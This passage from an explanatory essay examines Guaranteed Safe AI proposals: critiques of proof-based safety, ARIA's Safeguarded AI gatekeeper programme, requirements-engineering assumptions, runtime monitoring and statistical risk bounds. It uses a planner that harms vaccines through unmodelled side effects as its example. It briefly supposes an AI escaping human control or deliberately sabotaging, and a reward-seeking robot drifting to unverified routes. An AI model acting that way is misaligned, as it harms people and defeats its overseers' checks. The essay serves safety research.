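Dickson also accused the proposals' supporters of promising a 0% failure rate in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replied that the 2024 paper is more careful, since its specifications can contain probabilities and its guarantees can be limits on the chance of harm. The paper's definition does allow both, but this doesn't answer the objection about symbols, because a limit depends on the model just as a proof does. For example, the 0.1% figure for the vent is a valid limit within the street model.

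Both critics singled out machines that synthesise DNA, which Tegmark and Omohundro had earlier written should require proof of safety. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson compared the task with the state of the art in 2022, a simulation of 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to cause harm.

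Omohundro answered that nobody had proposed to compute which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would be proven to make only those. This is a much better proposal, because the proof concerns only the machine's output and needs no model of the body. The board needs that knowledge of the body instead, and if it lists a harmful sequence by mistake, the proof remains valid. However, the critics were attacking a real proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Omohundro, describe an agent that would use a world model relating molecular structure to disease to verify whether the risk of harmful uses of a given sequence stays below a set limit.

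Hatfield-Dodds also objected that nobody can usefully verify the billions of numbers inside a modern neural network. The 2024 paper mostly avoids this problem because its proposal doesn't depend on how the AI was built or whether anyone understands it, provided that a verifier checks each output before it takes effect. That leaves the world model as the weak point, and Hatfield-Dodds objected to it next.

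The paper anticipates the complaint that the world is too complicated to model, and offers three answers:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model gives a weak guarantee instead of a false one.
- An AI that could carry out an elaborate plan to escape human control would need accurate predictions, so accurate world models must be possible by the time such an AI exists.
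- Every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit.

The first answer works for uncertainty the designer knows about, as with the two models of the duct. The second is plausible for deliberate schemes but does not apply to accidents. An AI that sets out to ruin the vaccines has to know where they are, whereas the server-room planner ruined them without any information about the storeroom. The third is partly right. If a model states that the air pressure at the end of the duct is atmospheric, an auditor can question it. The assumption that nothing fragile lies beyond the duct is not written anywhere, so the auditor would have to notice that it is missing.

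A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* went further and called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be feasible without being vacuous. That is too sweeping, because engineers over-approximate successfully whenever they can limit what an action can affect, as with the sealed pipe. The challenge is fair for human behaviour and open-ended tasks, where nobody has yet shown how to set such limits. The commenter also thought that monitoring a system while it runs was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee. This is too harsh, since people have good reason to keep checking a model if their guarantee depends on it. Another participant thought that much of the programme was impractical but that its plans for securing software were worth saving.

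### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas has since moved in that direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme, in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. It originally aimed to have AI control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. Dalrymple hoped to build consensus that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, a verifier that blocks any output without a proof of safety.

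ARIA later gave up parts of this plan. In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper system. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would probably soon have most of the necessary skills. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, AI had advanced faster than expected, and the hope that developers might not release high-risk models openly had proved false. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

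The third criterion is easier to meet in cybersecurity. In a proof about software, the world model is mostly the semantics of a programming language or a processor, plus a *threat model*, which states what an attacker can do. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), describes the targets of "pure cyber" attacks, which work only by sending data to running code, as bounded and in principle fully describable.

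Proofs about code also take much less work than they used to. ARIA notes that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Dickson had expected AI to help with proving but saw modelling and specification as the main difficulty, and progress on proofs about compiled code does not answer that part of the criticism.

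ARIA warns in its call that a proof can miss problems because the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit real attacks, or the assumptions may fail in use. It therefore pairs the teams that build verified software with an independent team of attackers. In each eight-week cycle, the builders work for six weeks, the attackers spend one week trying to break the result, and everyone reviews the findings in the last week.

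A footnote in the call lists what "pure cyber" excludes: tricking people, misconfigured systems, tampering with suppliers, and physical leaks of information. These exclusions are large. ARIA cites an estimate that attacks without phishing, other deception or compromised suppliers account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The boundary between cyber and physical attacks is also hard to draw, since an attacker can trigger Rowhammer, a physical fault in memory chips, just by running code. ARIA hopes to extend proofs down to the hardware for reasons like this.

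One of ARIA's suggested targets is a controller for a private network, which tells each device which other devices it may contact. The team would prove that only authorised devices can learn about and reach the resources that the access policy allows them, even when someone adds a device or revokes its access. The proof would assume that the encrypted connection works and that whoever issues identities does so correctly. If a thief tricked the issuer into handing over an identity, the thief would get in and the proof would still be valid. Because the assumptions are stated, the network's owner at least knows to watch the issuer.

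The programme's documents still state its wider ambitions. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives its theory teams the goal of finding ways to "soundly over approximate" many kinds of application. Together, the teams are to define the necessary formal languages. A designer could use these languages to write down a credal set or a nondeterministic technician, but would still have to decide what to include.

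In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann describes certified planning tools whose guarantees hold "relative to a formal model". Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions. The thesis also takes up Dickson's earlier point that outsiders need some reason to believe a proof is about the system in front of them and not a different one.

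Ammann gives one example of a specification that bears directly on unmodelled effects: a limit on the probability of harm *relative to doing nothing*. This would rescue doing nothing from total havoc, since it adds no risk compared with itself. For any other plan, the result depends on how the model treats the rest of the world:

- If the vaccines' fate can differ freely between acting and doing nothing, any action might add up to 100 percentage points of risk, so every action fails.
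- If their fate must be the same in both cases, no action adds any risk, so every action passes, including opening the vent.

The second option assumes that the planner's actions do not affect the vaccines, which is what the certificate was supposed to establish. A usable model has to lie between the two options, and the designer needs evidence about the building to decide where.

None of the published plans for ARIA's programme includes a method for proving that a model of a physical place leaves nothing out. In its cybersecurity call, ARIA asks for proofs under clearly stated threat models and assumptions. In early December 2026, it was still accepting proposals for verified security software and had not yet announced its first-round selections. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

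## What evidence could show that a model omits no effect that matters?

Requirements engineers, who work out what software has to achieve before anyone writes it, have a short formula that explains why a correct program can still do the wrong thing. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in the 1990s:

S, K ⊢ R

The requirement R describes what people want to be true in the world. The specification S describes how the machine behaves at its interface with its surroundings. The domain knowledge K consists of facts about those surroundings that hold whatever the machine does. The sign ⊢ means that the left side is enough to prove the right. In these terms, a planner's safety specification is part of R, and its plan is S.

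The server room might look like this:

- R: the room cools down, and nothing else in the building suffers.
- S: open the vent, then close it.
- K: opening the vent cools the room, closing it doesn't heat the room, and neither action has any other effect that matters.

The last part of K can't move into S, because no instruction to a vent motor determines what is at the other end of the duct. A designer could try to prove it from further facts about the building, such as that the duct leads to the street and has no holes. Those facts belong in K too, and eventually someone has to inspect the building to check them. Zave has written that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing".

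### Getting into the zoo

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, worked through the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The software senses coins and pushes on the barrier, and it controls the lock. The requirement is that entries never outnumber coins. The software cannot sense entries, so the argument depends on two facts about the turnstile:

1. Nobody can push the barrier while it is locked. If the software keeps it locked unless coins outnumber pushes, then pushes ≤ coins.
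2. Every entry follows a push of its own, so entries ≤ pushes.
3. Therefore entries ≤ coins.

Jackson and Zave want designers to keep such facts separate from their wishes, and point out that observation could prove the facts false. For example, someone might see two pushes in a row with no entry between them.

However, they define an entry as an event in which a visitor pushes the barrier all the way and so gets into the zoo. Climbing the fence does not count as an entry, so the requirement holds however many people climb over. The definition leaves out the fence much as the planner's model leaves out the vaccines.

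In their course slides *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) instead use the example of a public park, with the requirement that nobody enter without paying. They therefore have to add to K that the barrier is the only way in. They split this into two conditions, that the fence is too tall to jump and that it is too deep to burrow under. An inspector can check both by measuring the fence's height and depth.

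Their slides also include a simplified account, from Jackson, of an airliner that overran a wet runway. The designers wanted the pilot to be able to use reverse thrust exactly when the plane was moving on the runway. They assumed that the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway, and that the sensors send pulses exactly when the wheels turn. The software allowed reverse thrust exactly when it received pulses, which meets the requirement if both assumptions hold. But on the wet runway the plane slid without its wheels turning, so the software blocked the pilot's command. Godfrey and colleagues conclude that showing a model is correct is an empirical matter, unlike proving things about the model, which is mathematics.

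Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, studied how researchers state such assumptions for software-controlled machines, such as cars and robots, by collecting 423 assumptions from 104 papers. They left out statements like "we assume the environment behaves reasonably", because no observation could show them to be false. "Opening the vent has no other effect that matters" is nearly as vague. To collect evidence for it, a designer has to replace it with claims that could fail a test, such as "no other room warms by more than half a degree within an hour of the vent opening".

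### Measuring more than the model mentions

A designer can test the claim that a model omits no effect that matters by carrying out the plan under supervision, with instruments that record more than the model's own variables. Many AI agents don't check the variables they already have. Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, describes agents that conclude a task is done because a software service accepted their request, without checking that anything changed. Park suggests, for example, that an agent booking a train wait for the confirmation email. This check is sensible, but it tests only the intended effect. To detect unintended effects, the trial also needs instruments where the model predicts no change.

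Choosing those places raises the old difficulty that nobody can list everything worth protecting. It helps to start from the ways an action can affect anything at all. Opening a vent moves air and heat, uses electricity and makes a noise. A thermometer in every room would detect the warm storeroom even if the person installing it didn't know what people kept there.

Evidence can also come from quantities that have to balance, such as energy. Suppose opening the vent removes 5 megajoules of heat from the server room, and instruments at the street end of the duct measure 5 megajoules coming out. Then hardly any heat is left to warm a storeroom, a bird's nest or anything else along the way, including things the model doesn't name. But a measurement error of 1% could hide 50 kilojoules, enough to warm two kilograms of vaccine by about 6 °C. The method also doesn't work for things that have no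 fixed total, such as mould spores or leaked information.

Trials need a comparison as well, because a storeroom also warms up on sunny days. The designer could toss a coin each morning to decide whether the vent opens that day, then compare the two groups of days. A difference too large to be due to chance would show that the vent is responsible, even if nobody knew how.

This evidence is easier to gather if the system can affect very little. A robot with a small battery in a sealed room has few ways of affecting anything outside, so there is less to measure. Godfrey and colleagues suggest a similar physical limit for traffic lights, whose safety depends on drivers obeying them. Steel walls would rise from the road on red. Engineers would no longer have to assume that drivers obey the lights, but they would still have to assume that the walls work.

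### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

A trial can also go out of date. A builder may extend the duct, or the vaccines may arrive a month after the tests. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, therefore propose that a system keep checking its assumptions while it works. The designer looks for a set of assumptions A about the surroundings that meets two conditions:

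- If A holds, the system provably satisfies its specification.
- The system can check A efficiently as it runs.

Ideally, A would be the weakest sufficient assumption, so that it excludes as few situations as possible. In practice, the designer may have to settle for a stronger one that sensors can check. For example, a self-driving car might monitor the speed of nearby vehicles and estimate their drivers' intentions to check that its proof of keeping a safe distance still applies. If A does not hold, the car needs a fallback. Seshia and colleagues mention the Simplex technique, which pairs a complex, error-prone module with a verified safe backup.

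*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies this approach to systems that perceive the world through a neural network. A program calculates the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the rest of the system is safe. Proving that the network always satisfies this assumption is infeasible, partly because nobody can model the sensor and the random conditions around it well enough. So a monitor checks the outputs against the assumption during use.

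In the server room, assumption A might be that the air at the far end of the duct stays close to the outdoor temperature. If a thermometer there showed otherwise, the controller would shut the vent and run the cooler. The warning has to come before the warmth harms the vaccines. If they can stand ten minutes of it, a reading every minute is enough, because the vent closes in seconds. A laboratory test of the vaccines a week later would come too late to trigger the fallback. The fallback also depends on its own domain knowledge, for example that running the cooler won't trip the circuit that keeps the storeroom cold.

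If the specification doesn't protect what is in the storeroom, a program looking for the weakest sufficient assumption will leave the storeroom out, so someone would need another reason to put a thermometer there. In the 2020 version of their paper, Seshia and colleagues list "unknown variables" first among the difficulties of modelling an AI system's environment, and expect there will always be situations without a provable guarantee. Monitoring works best for assumptions the designer has written down but cannot be sure of.

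Even known assumptions about sensors often go unstated. When Li and colleagues labelled the assumptions in their survey by subject, 53.8% of the labels concerned the model and only 8.5% sensing or perception. They caution that their sample probably over-represents work on modelling and verification, and that some authors may have left assumptions out for lack of space. Such assumptions can be stated precisely. One paper in the survey proves safety on condition that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. A program can count the missing measurements and raise an alarm when there are too many.

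### A thousand runs without harm

Trials also allow a designer to put a number on the remaining risk. Suppose that the planner cools the room 1,000 times, that the runs are independent, and that instruments able to detect any harm detect none. If the chance of harm in each run is p, the chance of 1,000 harmless runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

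If the true risk were above 0.3% per run, a result this good would happen less than 5% of the time. In this sense, 0.3% is a 95% upper bound on the risk. For other large numbers of runs, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of runs.

A planner that opens the vent ten times a day could stay within this bound and still do harm about 11 times a year. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million harmless runs, or 820 years at ten a day.

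Li and colleagues recommend stating guarantees with two numbers: the risk that the tests were unrepresentative by chance, and the risk that the next run goes wrong even if the tests were representative. Here those numbers are 5% and 0.3%.

A thousand runs in one building sample many days but only one building. If the duct there leads outdoors, the runs provide no evidence about the building next door, where it leads to the storeroom. A single run next door with a thermometer in the storeroom would reveal the problem, because the vent warms the storeroom every time. Repeated runs help detect harms that happen only occasionally, such as when the wind blows warm air back in through a window.

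### Estimating what has not happened yet

The 0.3% bound uses only the fact that no harm occurred. The harmless surprises in a trial contain information too. Suppose that the instruments recorded many kinds of unexpected effect, most of them repeatedly, but that four kinds appeared exactly once. In one run a draught slammed a door, in another a ceiling tile came loose, and so on. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next run shows a kind of effect nobody has seen is

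(kinds seen exactly once) / (number of runs) = 4/1,000 = 0.4%

The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It works by treating each of the 1,000 runs as if it were new and comparing it with the other 999. Four runs showed a kind of effect that occurred in no other run, so the chance that the next run will show a kind not seen in the first 1,000 should be about four in 1,000.

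This is an estimate, not an upper bound. It depends on only four events, so the true figure could easily be half or twice as large. It also counts new effects of every kind, most of which may be harmless. If no kind of effect had appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but the upper bound on harm would still be 0.3%.

*STADS* (2018) brought these methods into software testing from ecology, where researchers use them to estimate how many species they have missed. It applies them to *fuzzing*, in which one program feeds another a huge number of generated inputs to see what breaks. Each path that an input can take through the code counts as a species. The Good–Turing formula then estimates how likely the next input is to find a new path. Another formula, Chao1, estimates how many paths exist in total:

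paths seen + (paths seen once)² / (2 × paths seen twice)

If 20 paths have been seen, four of them once and two of them twice, the estimated total is 20 + 16/4 = 24, so about four remain to be found. Ecologists generally treat this estimate as a minimum.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes using the Good–Turing estimate to certify software. After looking for security flaws, an assessor would report the *residual risk*, the probability that an attacker finds a flaw the assessor missed. Certification companies would set limits on this risk, and each certificate would state the conditions under which the figure holds, including that the attacker has no more resources and no better fuzzer than the assessor. The paper presents this as a vision that still needs plenty of work, but a certificate that estimates what the tests missed is more honest than one that reports only a pass.

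### When the numbers mislead

The Good–Turing estimate rises with the number of effects seen exactly once, so an effect that no instrument detects never raises it, even after many runs. *STADS* therefore addresses the risk of missing *detectable* vulnerabilities. A crash is easy to detect, but a program that gives a wrong answer without crashing may appear to work.

Delayed effects cause a similar error. Suppose each run takes an hour and a laboratory needs six weeks to test the vaccines for damage. A thousand runs take about as long, so the first run's results are only just arriving when the last run ends. Damage can also build up over many runs. If each run uses up a little of a vaccine's shelf life, the runs are not independent, and a thousand harmless runs are no evidence that the two-thousandth will be harmless.

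The formulas also assume that future runs resemble the tested ones. *STADS* notes that most of its methods need the probability of each kind of behaviour to stay roughly constant, whereas some fuzzers choose their next inputs based on what they have already found. A planner that searches for the best plan breaks this assumption much more severely. Suppose 1,000 of a million possible plans do harm that the model omits. If testers try 1,000 plans at random, there is a 37% chance that they find none of the harmful ones. They then correctly report, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.3% of plans are harmful. But if the harm saves money, the cheapest plan may well be harmful, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem suggests, and a planner that minimizes cost will then choose it every time.

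To cover whatever the planner chooses, the testers could run every plan 1,000 times. For all the plans that did no harm, they could then claim an upper bound of

ln(1,000,000 / 0.05) / 1,000 ≈ 1.7%

This holds for all of those plans at once, so it doesn't matter how the planner chooses among them. But the test takes a billion runs, which is possible only in simulation, and a simulation includes the storeroom only if somebody added it.

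Testing the planner instead of the plans takes much less work. The testers draw 1,000 tasks at random from those the planner will be given in use, let it search for a plan for each, and carry out the plans it chooses. If none of them does harm, the 0.3% bound applies to the plans the planner chooses. The bound stops applying if the tasks or the buildings change, or if an update lets the planner search more extensively. An AI system that changes every few months would need a new count after each change.

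### Calibrating a learned world model

Some agents learn a world model from experience and keep revising it. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes checking such a model continuously against reality. A verifier would issue a certificate stating whether the agent meets its specification in the model and how closely the model matches the world. If the margin of safety became too small, the verifier could reject a risky change of behaviour or send the agent to collect more data.

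Delgrange's example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. It has learned mostly in the main corridor, then discovers that a rarely used shortcut would earn it more reward. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. A well-calibrated verifier would mark the route as uncertified for lack of data. The robot's search for more reward leads it to the route where its model is least reliable, an effect that random testing misses.

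Delgrange also points to *safe policy improvement*, in which the agent keeps every model consistent with its data and changes its behaviour only if the change is better under all of them. Existing versions need a lot of data and don't scale to large problems. Current estimates of a model's error tend to be overcautious and often assume that the agent has already explored everywhere. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

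A server-room agent with this kind of verifier would have one advantage over the original planner. The verifier would not certify a plan to open the vent the first time the agent considered it, because the agent would have no data about what happens next. But after some supervised trials the action would be familiar, and whether the agent had learned about the storeroom would depend on what it could measure.

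The usual measures of error compare rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Suppose the learned model treats "cool room, good vaccines" and "cool room, ruined vaccines" as the same state. The reward ignores vaccines, and the vent and the cooler work the same way in both cases, so merging the two states adds no measured error. The model could score perfectly on accuracy while the agent repeatedly ruined deliveries of vaccines. If the model also had to predict a storeroom thermometer's reading, its error would show up the first time the vent opened.
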